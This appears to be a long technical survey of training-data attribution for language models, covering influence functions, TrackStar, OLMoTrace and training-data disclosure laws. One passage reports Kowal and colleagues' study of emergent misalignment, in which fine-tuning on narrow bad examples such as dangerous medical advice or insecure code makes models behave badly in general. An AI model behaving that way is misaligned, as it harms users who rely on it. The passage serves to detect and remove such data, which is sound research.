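These examples warrant some caution. Grosse and colleagues chose several from further down the rankings and hid sequences whose influence came from only a few tokens, without knowing whether those scores were errors. Many of the responses also came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant, while the influence scores came from smaller pretrained models. The scores show what might have made a response available to the assistant before fine-tuning, not why it gave that response.

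### Many documents, each with a small effect

A score of 1 means that adding one more copy of a sequence to the training data would multiply the probability of the whole completion by about 2.7. Grosse and colleagues plotted scores for eight queries on the 52-billion-parameter model. No sequence scored above 1, and few scored above 0.1, which corresponds to a rise in probability of about 10 per cent. The completions were far too improbable for any one of these sequences to account for them.

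The highest influence scores followed a power law, with a few sequences scoring far higher than most. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 per cent of sequences, which was still tens of thousands of them, supplied between 12 and 52 per cent of the total positive influence, depending on the query.

A trace can find a text that contains a famous quotation and still assign it almost no influence. Given the opening of *Anna Karenina*, "Happy families are all alike;", the largest model could complete the sentence. The top-ranked sequence was a book review that quotes the sentence in full, but its score was only 0.009, which means that another copy of the review would have raised the probability of the completion by less than 1 per cent. This is probably because a great many pages quote the line, so the completion is overdetermined.

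An auditor who reads only the ranking would name the review as the source, but its score is so small that discrediting this one page would give almost no reason to doubt the completion. For a belief with many sources, it is more useful to ask how much of the total influence comes from unreliable publishers. Adding up individual scores estimates this only roughly because, as Sindlinger and colleagues note, leave-one-out effects can miss the combined effect of a group of documents.

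### Word order

Grosse and colleagues noticed that the most influential training sequences for "The first President of the United States was George Washington" always mentioned the office before the name. To test whether the order mattered, they invented the fact that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff and wrote candidate training sentences in various forms. Without training the model on these sentences, they estimated the influence each would have had on the completion "Zorald Pfaff".

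Rewording a sentence made little difference to its influence as long as the meaning stayed the same and the name came last. Putting the name first reduced the influence sharply. Some influence remained, but deleting the words about the presidency did not change it, so it came essentially from the name alone. Translation showed a similar effect. A set of English sentences, each followed by its Mandarin translation, had an influence of 0.116 on an English-to-Mandarin query. With the order reversed, the influence was 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

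Grosse and colleagues suggest that this happens because a transformer processes the words it has already read from its lower layers upwards, but has to form the word it is about to predict in its upper layers. Training on a sentence that opens with "Zorald Pfaff" would therefore change how the lower layers handle the name, which does little to help the upper layers produce it.

If a page states "Anna is the mother of Boris", it may score close to zero when an auditor asks the model to complete "The mother of Boris is" and traces the answer "Anna". The same page may rank near the top when the auditor traces "Boris" as the completion of "Anna is the mother of". A low score in one direction therefore doesn't rule out the page as a source. An auditor has to trace both directions, and may find that the model learned each from a different publisher.

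The experiment estimates influence for small changes around the finished model's parameters. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that actual training on a fact in one order might still teach the model that fact in the other order, through larger changes that the estimates miss.

### Factual questions and reasoning questions

Ruis and colleagues studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They sampled 5 million documents of 512 tokens (2.5 billion tokens) from across the pretraining data and used EK-FAC to rank them by influence on the answers to 80 questions per model. Half the questions were factual, chosen so that each model answered half of them correctly. The other half required two-step arithmetic, either finding the slope between two points or solving a linear equation, and the models wrote out their working. Ruis and colleagues divided each score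 by the negative log-probability of the answer, because longer answers contain more to explain.

They also tested the method by retraining, which Grosse and colleagues had not done. They removed the most influential documents from a 7-billion-parameter model's fine-tuning data and trained the model again. Its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random or by gradient similarity. This supports using the scores to find groups of documents that matter, at least in fine-tuning.

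Ruis and colleagues looked for the answer to each question in its 500 most influential documents. They searched with keywords and with a larger language model, then checked the hits by hand. For reasoning questions, they also counted cases in which the individual steps appeared in different documents.

| | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | 55% | 30% |
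| Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |
| Slope questions with a method for finding slopes in the top 100 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Sindlinger and colleagues later cited the range of 30 to 55 per cent in a summary of how well influence functions retrieve facts. The range is a poor estimate of how often an auditor would find the source of a belief, because the percentages include questions that the models got wrong and the search covered only a sample of the training data. The percentages also don't show that tracing gets harder as models grow, because the larger model's factual questions were more obscure, such as when the Beinecke Library opened.

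A document that influenced one slope question tended to influence the others similarly, whereas most factual questions had unrelated sets of influential documents. Individual documents also usually had less influence on answers to reasoning questions than to factual ones, relative to the length and difficulty of the answer. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures they could apply to new numbers. One of the influential documents was a JavaScript function that computes the slope of a line from any two points.

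They also consider the opposite explanation, that the models retrieved answers from rare documents missing from the sample. The arithmetic questions provide the best evidence against this. For 13 of the 20, a search of part of the sample found documents containing answers to individual steps, but none of those documents had ranked in the top 500. The evidence is weaker for slopes and equations, where the same search found answers to only three steps. Control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning mostly lacked the shared pattern of influence, so superficial resemblance is unlikely to explain that pattern.

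The study confirmed the 2023 finding that the top of the rankings follows a power law, this time on another company's models. Like the 2023 study, it ignored influence through the attention layers and did not trace how fine-tuning data affected the answers it studied.

### Beliefs that no document states

A model can calculate that the line through (2, 1) and (5, 13) has a slope of 4 even if that statement appears nowhere in its training data. It needs only the two points and a method for finding the slope. A search for documents that state the result would return nothing, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that the claim has no basis in the training data.

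The same can happen with claims about people and events. If a web page gives the wrong year for a politician's birth, a model may get her age at an election wrong even though no page mentions her age. To find the source of the error, an auditor would have to break the claim into the facts it depends on and trace each one. Influence scores might lead to the page directly, but Ruis and colleagues tested only mathematics, so their results don't show how often that would work.

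A document that teaches an unreliable method can cause errors that no document states. For example, a popular tutorial that inverts the slope formula could make a model wrong about the slopes of thousands of lines. Ruis and colleagues found a pattern in which one document has a similar influence on many questions, and this pattern could help expose such a source. An auditor would need to trace a group of related errors and look for documents that influence all of them.

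### Surface form, and an alternative to the test sentence

Critics of these methods argue that a high score often reflects shared wording or a broad topic. Sindlinger and colleagues say the 2023 study found that surface features drive the scores. That description fits the study's smallest model and its word-order result, but it fits the largest model poorly, since that model's top sequences often shared a theme with the query but few words. They also object that neither large study used controlled retraining to verify that high-scoring documents had the property under investigation.

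Even within one model, the training text that influence functions identify depends on which layers the calculation includes. For the inflation query on the 52-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues got a text about the Consumer Price Index when they restricted the calculation to the upper third of the layers. With the middle third, they got a list of economic indicators that does not mention the index.

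Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They attribute this to approximation errors and uncertain convergence during fine-tuning, and add that a change in a model's parameters need not produce a corresponding change in its behaviour. If this last point is right, a better approximation of the curvature would not be enough.

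Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, locate part of the problem in the query. The usual method traces one particular string of text, so documents that resemble the string have an advantage. They propose tracing a direction inside the model instead. At each layer, a model represents its input as a list of numbers called activations, and a direction $v$ in the space of these lists can correspond to a concept. A linear probe, for example, is a simple classifier that finds a direction separating texts with some property from texts without it. The strength of the concept on an input $q$ is $f_v(q)=v^{\top}a(q)$, where $a(q)$ is the list of activations. Concept Influence puts the gradient of this quantity in place of the gradient of the loss:

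$$-\nabla f_v(q)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z).$$

With this sign, a positive score means that training on document $z$ strengthens the concept.

Kowal and colleagues tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow bad examples makes it behave badly in general. They mixed harmless examples with an equal number of bad ones, such as dangerous medical advice or insecure code, and fine-tuned models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They then removed the examples that each method ranked highest, retrained, and had another language model rate how evil the answers were. On the 7-billion-parameter model, Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets and took about as much compute as an ordinary influence function. A much simpler score, the product of $v$ with a training example's activations, was competitive in many settings and took 57 seconds per thousand examples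 instead of about 1,160.

The experiment tested character traits, not factual beliefs. "Evil" is a broad property that no single sentence captures, so replacing the sentence makes sense. A belief such as "Anna is the mother of Boris" is specific, and an auditor would first have to find a direction that represents this claim rather than motherhood or Boris in general. The fast version also loses much of what makes influence useful. As Kowal and colleagues point out, it gives high scores to examples that resemble what the model would have written anyway, and training on such examples changes little.

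## TrackStar: searching a whole pretraining corpus

The influence studies at Anthropic and Cohere scored only part of the training text. In October 2024, Chang and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced TrackStar, a gradient method that can score every passage. They used it to look for the sources of 5,415 facts in all 365 million passages of C4, the web text on which they had trained their 8-billion-parameter model. TrackStar was better than keyword search at finding passages that change the model's answer, but worse at finding passages that state the fact.

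### How the score works

TrackStar turns each text $z$ into a list of 65,536 numbers, $G(z)$, and scores a passage by how closely its list points in the same direction as the query's:

$$G(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt{V}},\qquad \text{score}(z,q)=\frac{G(z)\cdot G(q)}{\lVert G(z)\rVert\,\lVert G(q)\rVert}.$$

The calculation starts with $\nabla L(z)$, the gradient of the loss on a training passage or query $z$. For a passage, this is the sum of the gradients for all its tokens, and for a query, it is the sum for only the answer's tokens. The gradient is taken with respect to almost all of the model's parameters, whereas the Anthropic study used only those in the perceptron layers.

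Some parameters have large gradients whatever the text is about, and they would dominate the comparison without a correction. TrackStar therefore divides each entry of the gradient by its typical size, $\sqrt{V}$. Adafactor, the algorithm used to train the model, already estimates $V$ to scale its steps, so dividing by $\sqrt{V}$ also makes the score better reflect how training changed the parameters.

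The result still has billions of entries, so the matrix $P$ compresses it by random projection, as TRAK does. TrackStar groups the model's 32 layers into eight blocks, each with an attention part and a perceptron part. It compresses each of these 16 parts to 4,096 numbers, for a total of 65,536. Compression saves space but loses some accuracy. For the 8-billion-parameter model, results were still improving at 65,536 numbers, but memory limits ruled out using more.

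The matrix $R$ records which directions are common among the compressed gradients, and $R^{-1/2}$ shrinks those directions. Applying it to both the passage and the query is equivalent to putting $R^{-1}$ between them, where the influence function has the inverse Hessian. When Chang and colleagues computed $R$ from training text alone, many top passages merely imitated the form of the question, such as "is located in the following country:". They therefore mixed in a second matrix computed from the queries themselves:

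$$R=\lambda R_{\text{queries}}+(1-\lambda)R_{\text{training}}.$$

TrackStar uses $\lambda = 0.99$ for C4, which reduces the weight of roughly the 1,000 strongest directions that the queries have in common. In a test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, mixing raised the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) from 0.295 to 0.365. Mixing also makes a passage's score depend on the auditor's other queries, so two auditors who trace the same claim alongside different questions may get different rankings.

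Finally, TrackStar scales both lists to length one. Suppose a query's list is (1, 0), a short relevant passage's is (2, 0), and a long, mostly irrelevant passage's is (10, 30). A plain dot product gives the short passage 2 and the long one 10. After scaling, the short passage scores 1 and the long one 0.32. One drawback is that scaling increases the weight of a single mention in a very short text. Sindlinger and colleagues also scale gradients to length one, and in one of their experiments 22 per cent of the top-ranked sentences were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

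After scaling, the score measures how specifically a passage pushes the model towards an answer, but not how strongly. An auditor therefore can't read it as a change in probability, or add up the scores of one publisher's pages to estimate that publisher's share of the influence.

The index of all 365 million lists takes up 87 terabytes. An average C4 passage has about 440 tokens, so its list contains about 150 numbers per token. Once built, the index can be used for any number of queries. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, reduced the storage for a similar method by keeping each compressed gradient as two short factors. For 2.2 million fine-tuning examples, this cut the index from 1,639 to 81 gibibytes with a slight loss of quality, but they have not yet tried it on a pretraining corpus.

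### The tail-patch test

Chang and colleagues train the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and record the change in the probability of the correct answer. They call this extra step a tail patch, and they average the change over the top ten passages for each query. This avoids repeating the whole pretraining run with documents removed.

They also measured support, using another language model to judge each retrieved passage because C4 has no labels showing which passages state which facts. They checked the model's judgments by hand and found a false-positive rate of 13 per cent and a false-negative rate of 11 per cent.

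The table compares TrackStar with BM25, Gecko (a text-embedding model), and two reduced versions of TrackStar. "Gradient cosine" leaves out $R$, and "gradient dot product" also leaves out the scaling to length one.

| Method | MRR | Facts with a supporting passage in the top 10 | Tail-patch gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83 |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54 |
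| Gradient dot product | 0.003 | 1.5% | +0.04 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.252 | 39.3% | +1.95 |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11 |

TrackStar ranked a supporting passage in the top ten out of 365 million for half of the facts, while BM25 did so for five facts in six. But the passages TrackStar chose raised the answer's probability about two and a half times as much as BM25's passages did. In a later comparison by Sindlinger and colleagues, TrackStar was the best of three influence methods on facts, yet at most 35 per cent of its top ten sentences mentioned both entities that the fact connects.

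Chang and colleagues found the same gap on the Wikipedia sentences, which come from the T-REx dataset and are labelled with the facts they state. A tail patch on a labelled supporting sentence raised the answer's probability by 0.52 percentage points on average, compared with 0.41 for sentences retrieved by BM25 and 0.90 for those retrieved by TrackStar. TrackStar's sentences also had the largest effect with two other wordings of the questions.

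This comparison favours TrackStar, which could pick the sentences with the best-matching gradients from 19.6 million. Each fact has only a few labelled sentences, and nobody chose them for their effect on the model. TrackStar's choices also included supporting sentences for about half of the facts. The result shows that a sentence can state a fact and still have little effect on the model, but not that such sentences generally have less effect than others.

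### TRAK's failure on the full collection

Earlier fact-tracing experiments ranked only a few hundred candidates per query. If one irrelevant text in 10,000 outranks the right one, a list of 300 will usually contain none of these, but a collection of 19.6 million will contain about 2,000. When Chang and colleagues tested TRAK with 300 distractors per query, its MRR was 0.401, close to the published figure. On all 19.6 million sentences, its MRR was 0.001, and the sentences it chose slightly lowered the answer's probability.

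They blame two features of TRAK. It doesn't scale gradients to length one, and it weights tokens badly. TRAK uses gradients of the log-odds, and converting these to gradients of the loss requires multiplying each token's contribution by $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token. TRAK instead multiplies the whole text's gradient by the average of these factors. For a text of two tokens with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.1, the correct factors are 0.01 and 0.9, but TRAK uses 0.455 for both. The first token, from which the model has almost nothing left to learn, therefore counts about 45 times too much. With separate factors for each token, the MRR was 0.122.

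### Limits of the tail-patch test

*Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes the tail-patch score as a measure of "direct, causal impact". That is accurate for the effect of training a finished model on a passage, but leaving the passage out of the original training can have a different effect.

One reason is that the model may already have learned what a passage contains. Chang and colleagues split the T-REx results by whether the model had answered correctly. Labelled supporting sentences raised the probability of the right answer by 1.10 percentage points where the model had been wrong, but by only 0.32 where it had been right. Aeg passage from which the model learned a fact early in training could therefore score close to zero. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) make the same point about abilities.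 They also warn that an estimate of the effect of changing a document's weight does not justify a conclusion about the effect of removing it.

The test also gives a passage more weight than it had in pretraining, when each step covered 1,024 sequences. And it measures the effect on only one answer. Another training step on the web page that repeats "English and All Languages" might raise the probability of "English" for many questions about language. This would count as influence on the answer about Présent, although the page has no particular connection with Présent.

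The comparison with BM25 is also somewhat circular. The dot product of two gradients approximates the effect of a training step, as in TracIn, so a gradient method selects passages by something close to what the test measures. BM25 doesn't use gradients, so it has no comparable advantage. This advantage doesn't guarantee a high score, since the plain dot product gained only 0.04 points on C4.

Some independent evidence supports the test. With a 124-million-parameter model, Li and colleagues found that gradient methods with higher tail-patch scores also better predicted how models trained on random halves of the data would behave. A method that compares internal activations did not fit this pattern. So the test is a reasonable way to compare gradient methods, at least on small models, but these results don't validate it as evidence that a particular passage caused a particular belief. *From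 Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of filtering or reweighting data.

### Do influence and support converge?

Chang and colleagues trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on the same text in the same order. TrackStar ranked supporting sentences higher for larger models and later in training. They conclude that more capable models rely more on text that actually states a fact. If they are right, tracing should become more useful for judging sources as models improve.

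The evidence for this is indirect, because MRR depends on both the tracing method and the model. Perhaps larger models have gradients that separate facts more cleanly, which would help TrackStar find supporting sentences whether or not the model depended on them. A more direct test would compare the effects of supporting sentences with those of other sentences at each model size. Even in the largest model, labelled supporting sentences had less effect than the sentences TrackStar retrieved, and Chang and colleagues say that influence and support do not appear to converge entirely.

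The results for common facts also complicate the trend. Where the two entities in a fact appeared together in 100 to 1,000 C4 passages, close to 40 per cent of TrackStar's top passages supported the fact. The share fell for facts with more than 10,000 such passages. Some of the questions about these facts were faulty, but saturation (the shrinking of gradients once a model has learned a fact) may also have contributed. A more capable model presumably saturates on more facts, which could make its beliefs harder to trace. The three models tested had at most 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether saturation would outweigh the trend in much larger ones.

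### Tracing wrong answers

The traces of a model's mistakes are the most relevant ones for an auditor deciding whether to discount a belief. The 8-billion-parameter model answered 1,592 of the 5,415 questions incorrectly, and Chang and colleagues traced its wrong answers. For 28.5 per cent of these answers, TrackStar's top ten passages included one that supported the wrong answer.

Many of these answers turned out to be correct. The model gave Ricky Gervais's occupation as actor, where the answer key had "comedian", and he is both. It placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom, where the key had Australia, and both countries have one. Some questions made no sense, such as one about which country a place called "City" is in. The key had Finland, but the model answered "United States", and the top passage was about Many, a city in Louisiana. After Chang and colleagues removed the clearly ambiguous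 questions and the answers that didn't fit the question's form, only 966 wrong answers remained. So when a trace turns up support for a "wrong" answer, the error may be in the answer key rather than on the web page.

Most wrong answers had no supporting passage among the ten top-ranked passages. Only 7.1 per cent of all passages retrieved for wrong answers supported them, and a much larger share matched just part of the query or the answer, such as a person's first name. Chang and colleagues infer that the model was often guessing from partial information.

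The choice of questions affects these results. Chang and colleagues limited the facts that all three models got wrong to 100 in each of six frequency bands, or 600 in total. At least 992 of the largest model's 1,592 wrong answers therefore concern facts that a smaller model got right after training on the same passages, so a list of passages can't by itself explain those errors. The sample also contains relatively few of the hardest questions. On the full task, the largest model was right only 32.4 per cent of the time.

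### Discounting a belief that no source stated

If the model guessed, there may be no publisher whose reliability the auditor could check, but the auditor can still ask how reliable that kind of guess is. For the answer that Lars Johansson speaks Swedish, TrackStar's top passage was a genealogical note about a Lars Johan Larsson. For the answer that Jean-Baptiste Forest was born in Paris, it was a page about another Jean-Baptiste, who had turned a film into animated images. Both answers match the answer key, but a Swedish name is good evidence that someone speaks Swedish, while a French first name is poor evidence that someone was born in Paris. If the model had only names to go on, the auditor should trust the second belief much less than the first.

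These cases show that partial matches are not in themselves a sign of error. Sindlinger and colleagues used a version of the Anthropic study's method to rank sentences for facts that a model had learned from Wikipedia. Of the top-ten sentences, 66 per cent mentioned only one of the two entities.

A rough calculation suggests how much a missing source should increase doubt about an answer. Suppose that TrackStar finds support for 51.5 per cent of the model's correct answers, the same rate as for answers from the answer key, and for 28.5 per cent of its wrong ones. In this sample, 29 per cent of the model's answers were wrong. The error rate would be 38 per cent among answers without a supporting passage and 19 per cent among answers with one. A missing source would therefore justify some extra doubt, but most unsupported answers would still be correct. The true difference is probably larger,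 because some of the supported answers that the answer key marked wrong were correct.

A failed TrackStar search is also weak evidence that no source exists. BM25 found supporting passages for 84.5 per cent of the correct answers, so for at least a third of the facts, TrackStar's top ten missed a supporting passage that existed. Some of the apparent guesses may also repeat a page that TrackStar ranked too low. An auditor should search the training text for the claim itself before treating a belief as a guess.

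## OLMoTrace and provenance records: looking up where a claim appears

To search the training text for a claim, an auditor needs the text and an index that makes the search practical. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, provides both for its OLMo language models. Its tool OLMoTrace, released in April 2025, highlights the parts of a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data and shows documents that contain them. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, it searches 3.2 billion documents totaling 4.6 trillion tokens, including the examples that taught the model to behave as an assistant.

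Few other developers publish their training data. For most models, an outsider has to rely on audits of public datasets and on summaries required by law, which name datasets or websites but not individual documents.

### How the index works

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe an index called a suffix array. A suffix is everything from a given position to the end of the text. The text "the cat saw the cow" has five suffixes, one for each word, and the index lists them in alphabetical order:

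1. cat saw the cow
2. cow
3. saw the cow
4. the cat saw the cow
5. the cow

Every occurrence of a phrase begins a suffix, so sorting the suffixes puts all the occurrences next to each other. Suppose a model answers "the cat ran". That answer would fall between the third and fourth entries in the sorted list. The longest match must be with one of these two neighbours, and here it is "the cat". Starting from the answer's second word, the same procedure finds "cat", which OLMoTrace discards because it is part of a longer match. The word "ran" has no match.

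Each step of the search halves the remaining list, so about 40 steps are enough for trillions of tokens. Ai2 splits the index into 12 parts, and each step takes two disk reads in each part, or 960 reads per token of the answer. Ai2's disks can perform 80,000 reads a second. In *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025), the project's technical lead estimates that looking up every span of a 450-token answer separately would take 97 million reads, or about 20 minutes.

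Liu and colleagues timed OLMoTrace on 98 conversations from Ai2's internal use, with answers averaging 458 tokens. Finding the matches and fetching the documents took 4.46 seconds on average. The index files are stored on 40 terabytes of disks, less than half the space that TrackStar's index needed for a far smaller collection.

### Which matches the user sees

A matching span must begin and end with whole words and may not run past the end of a sentence. An answer can contain many such spans, most of them uninteresting, so OLMoTrace ranks them by multiplying the frequencies of the tokens in each span. It keeps one span for every 20 tokens of the answer, choosing those with the lowest products. For example, a span of eight tokens that each make up 1 per cent of the training text has a product of $10^{-16}$. A span of four tokens that each occur once in 100,000 has a product of $10^{-20}$,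 so it ranks higher despite being shorter.

For each span it keeps, OLMoTrace fetches up to ten documents, choosing at random if there are more. It then ranks all the fetched documents with BM25, using the user's question and the model's whole answer as the query. This favours documents that share the answer's subject as well as the matched phrase.

Liu and colleagues asked a human expert to rate the top five documents for each of the 98 conversations, from 0 for a different topic to 3 for a direct match in topic and scope. The first document averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43. After finding that ratings by the language model GPT-4o had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the expert's, they used GPT-4o's ratings to adjust the system. With the final settings, GPT-4o rated 63 per cent of first documents and 55 per cent of the top five as 2 or 3. These figures may be slightly too high,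 because GPT-4o's ratings also guided the choice of settings.

A bigger limitation for an auditor is that the scale measures relevance to the topic, so a page that contradicts the answer could still score 3. The evaluation therefore doesn't show how often the documents support what the model said. It also didn't test whether the documents influenced the answer.

### An informative match and a commonplace one

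Ai2's announcement of OLMoTrace, *Going beyond open data*, describes how the tool helped explain a false claim by the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The model gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2023, although its pretraining data ended in December 2022. OLMoTrace matched the words "of my last update in August 2023" to examples used in post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

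This match is informative because the matched words contain the false claim, and few other sources are plausible. Text collected by the end of 2022 is unlikely to mention an update in August 2023, so the model probably learned the date at a later stage of training. Ai2 responded by removing material with such dates from the post-training data of its 32-billion-parameter model. A stricter test would have been to retrain the 13-billion-parameter model without those examples and ask it again.

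The software developer Simon Willison got a much less useful result from OLMoTrace. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM* (2025), he describes asking one of Ai2's newer models to write a conference biography of him. The model's visible reasoning included the false claims that he had co-founded the company Cohere and worked at Anthropic. OLMoTrace matched the phrase "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in" to a document about a different man, and "societal implications of technology, emphasizing the" to a passage about innovation. None of the documents he saw were about him.

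Many biographies could contain either phrase, so we can't tell from these matches where the false claims came from. The claims could still come from the training data, because a page could include the claim that Willison "joined Anthropic" without sharing any long phrase with the model's answer.

An auditor can get around this by searching for the claim's key terms instead of the answer's wording. Infini-gram, the search engine behind OLMoTrace, accepts queries that join terms with AND. According to its *API Endpoint* documentation, it finds passages where the terms occur within 100 tokens of each other, a limit that users can raise to 1,000. A search for "Willison" and "Anthropic" could find a page that makes the claim in different words. The documentation lists indexes for the OLMo 2 models' training data but none for Olmo 3's, so Willison's case would need a new index. The engine also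 only samples the documents containing very common terms, according to the documentation, so a count of zero for two such terms does not prove that they never occur together.

### Why a match does not establish a cause

Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the model's answer or as evidence for it. They chose word-for-word matching partly because they thought influence functions would take too much computation on trillions of tokens. They also assume that text which overlaps with an answer is likely to have influenced it. The TrackStar experiments give some reason to doubt this assumption, since keyword matches had less effect on the model's answers than passages chosen by their gradients.

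Ai2 has been less cautious in its publicity. In *Olmo 3*, the November 2025 announcement of its next models, it wrote that OLMoTrace lets users see "not only what the model is doing, but why". The tool's matches can suggest an explanation, as with the August 2023 date, but an auditor has to confirm it some other way.

Small changes in wording can also hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes preliminary tests of OLMoTrace on code whose variables and functions had been renamed. Each changed name interrupted the match. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace's mean reciprocal rank was 30 to 45 percentage points below that of a competing method. Rewording a factual claim is just as easy and could interrupt a match in the same way.

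Matches may also fall outside the part of an answer that matters. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace to examine a model's moral judgements in several languages. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86 per cent were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12 per cent in its explanation and about 1 per cent in its decision. A decision is usually much shorter than the reasoning behind it, which may explain much of the difference. Even so, an auditor should check whether a highlighted span contains the claim under investigation.

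### Open training data since OLMo 2

Ai2 extended OLMoTrace to Olmo 3, whose main pretraining mixture contains 5.9 trillion tokens drawn from a collection of 9.3 trillion. Ai2 released all the training data for download and updated the models to Olmo 3.1 in December 2025.

Publishing the documents also lets outsiders use methods other than text search. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes a study by Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty, who sampled 5.68 million of Olmo 3's training documents and estimated their influence on four benchmarks. When they made the model "unlearn" the literary documents with the most influence on a test of social reasoning, its score on that test fell further than when it unlearned random literary documents. The study concerned an ability rather than a factual belief, but it shows how researchers can follow up a trace when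 they have the model and its data. In September, Ai2 (2026) reported that another outside group, Goodfire, had used Ai2's open post-training data to trace unwanted behaviour.

### Records for models with unpublished data

When a developer keeps its training text secret, an auditor can search a public collection that probably overlaps with it. Most pretraining datasets draw on Common Crawl, an archive of web pages with about a petabyte of text. OLMoTrace's technical lead estimated that storing a suffix array for all of it in the cloud would cost $560,000 a month, so he worked with Hao Xu on a compressed index. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, 2025) describes this index, which is meant to search text at the scale of the internet. The index covers 46 terabytes of text, including the first three months of Common Crawl's 2025 archive.

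Such a search can find a document that states a claim, but it cannot show that the model trained on that document, because developers filter their data and add material from elsewhere. The pages that a chatbot cites after searching the web do not show what it trained on either, since the chatbot finds them while answering and may never have trained on them.

Dataset audits are less detailed. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) used annotators guided by legal and AI experts to trace the licences, conditions and sources of 1,858 datasets in 44 collections. All were datasets for fine-tuning, the kind of data that apparently gave OLMo 2 its false date. The audit identifies the sources of whole datasets, but an auditor who knows that a model trained on one of them, and can download it, can search it for a claim. The audit alone can't show which datasets a developer used if the developer keeps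 them secret, and it doesn't cover the web text from which a model learns most of its facts.

Since then, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to disclose some of this information themselves by publishing a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, published on 24 July 2025, sets a "common minimal baseline" for these summaries. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a summary lists all large public datasets, describes private ones, names the developer's web crawlers, and states when they collected data.

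The template's most useful requirement for tracing is that developers list the top 10 per cent of domain names by the amount of content scraped, as Bertuzzi reported in *AI companies get new EU template to disclose content* (2025). If a developer scraped two million domains, its summary would name only 200,000 of them. The list would probably omit a small site that publishes false stories, so the site's absence would be weak evidence that the developer hadn't scraped it.

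If the site does appear on the list, the auditor learns that the developer scraped it, but not whether the page with the claim was included or affected the model. A large platform may also host pages by thousands of authors who vary in reliability. An outsider therefore can't use the summary to trace an individual claim.

California's Assembly Bill 2013 requires less detail. Developers of generative AI must post a "high-level summary" of the datasets they used (California Legislature, 2024). The law covers systems released since 1 January 2022 and available to Californians. The governor signed it on 28 September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Generative artificial intelligence* timeline. Jones Day counts 12 required disclosures in *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025), including the sources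 or owners of the datasets, the types of data and the number of data points.

These disclosures identify datasets, but an entry such as "publicly available web pages" would give an auditor nothing to search. Conventus Law notes that the law doesn't define "high-level" and has no compliance mechanism. The summary could help an auditor who already suspects a particular dataset, but outsiders can't use it alone to trace a single claim.

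### Copies, translations and machine-written text

Even a complete record of the training documents may not lead to a claim's original author. The most common obstacle is copying. While preparing data for Olmo 3, OLMoTrace's technical lead searched for repeated passages of at least 500 characters in a Common Crawl collection that already excluded exact duplicates of whole documents. Removing those passages cut the collection by 14 per cent.

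His method keeps one copy of each repeated passage. It compares only the text, so it cannot tell the original from the copies. The surviving copy might be on a site that republished a news agency's report without credit. A trace would then lead to the republisher, and the auditor might distrust a claim that came from a careful reporter, or trust one that a reputable site had copied from a careless source.

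Copying also makes it hard to count independent sources. In Ai2's announcement, OLMoTrace shows ten documents with the same sentence saying that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. Ten is the most the tool fetches for one span, so there may be many more. But a long sentence that appears word for word in several documents was often copied from one of them or from a common source. A method that finds only identical wording is therefore especially likely to present one source as many. Ten pages that each worded the fact differently would be better evidence, but OLMoTrace might not find them.

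Translation removes the shared wording, so an exact search misses the kind of cross-language influence that the Anthropic study found. An auditor can translate the claim and search again, or search for names, dates and numbers, which often stay the same across languages. If the search finds an uncredited translation, the auditor still has to work out who wrote the original.

Text written by a language model may have no identifiable original. In *Attribution in the Age of AI* (2026), Jack Hardinges and Irina Bejan argue that when AI systems give no sources, readers lose the connection between a piece of knowledge and the people behind it. If someone publishes an unsourced answer and a developer collects the page for training, a provenance record can identify the website and collection date, but not what the model that wrote the answer learned the claim from. An auditor would have to trace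 that model too, probably without access to its training data.

OLMo's false date may be an example. "My last update in August 2023" is a typical chatbot disclaimer, so another chatbot probably wrote the post-training examples that contained it. The date may have been correct for that chatbot and become false only when OLMo learned to repeat it.

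## Invented facts with a known source: FakeWiki and the Controlled Attribution Benchmark

Even when an auditor finds a page that makes a claim, the model may have learned the claim elsewhere. Experimenters can rule this out by inventing the facts. A model that states the length of an invented river either guessed or learned the number from text the experimenters wrote. The numbered entities in FTRACE were also invented, but they appeared only in short template sentences.

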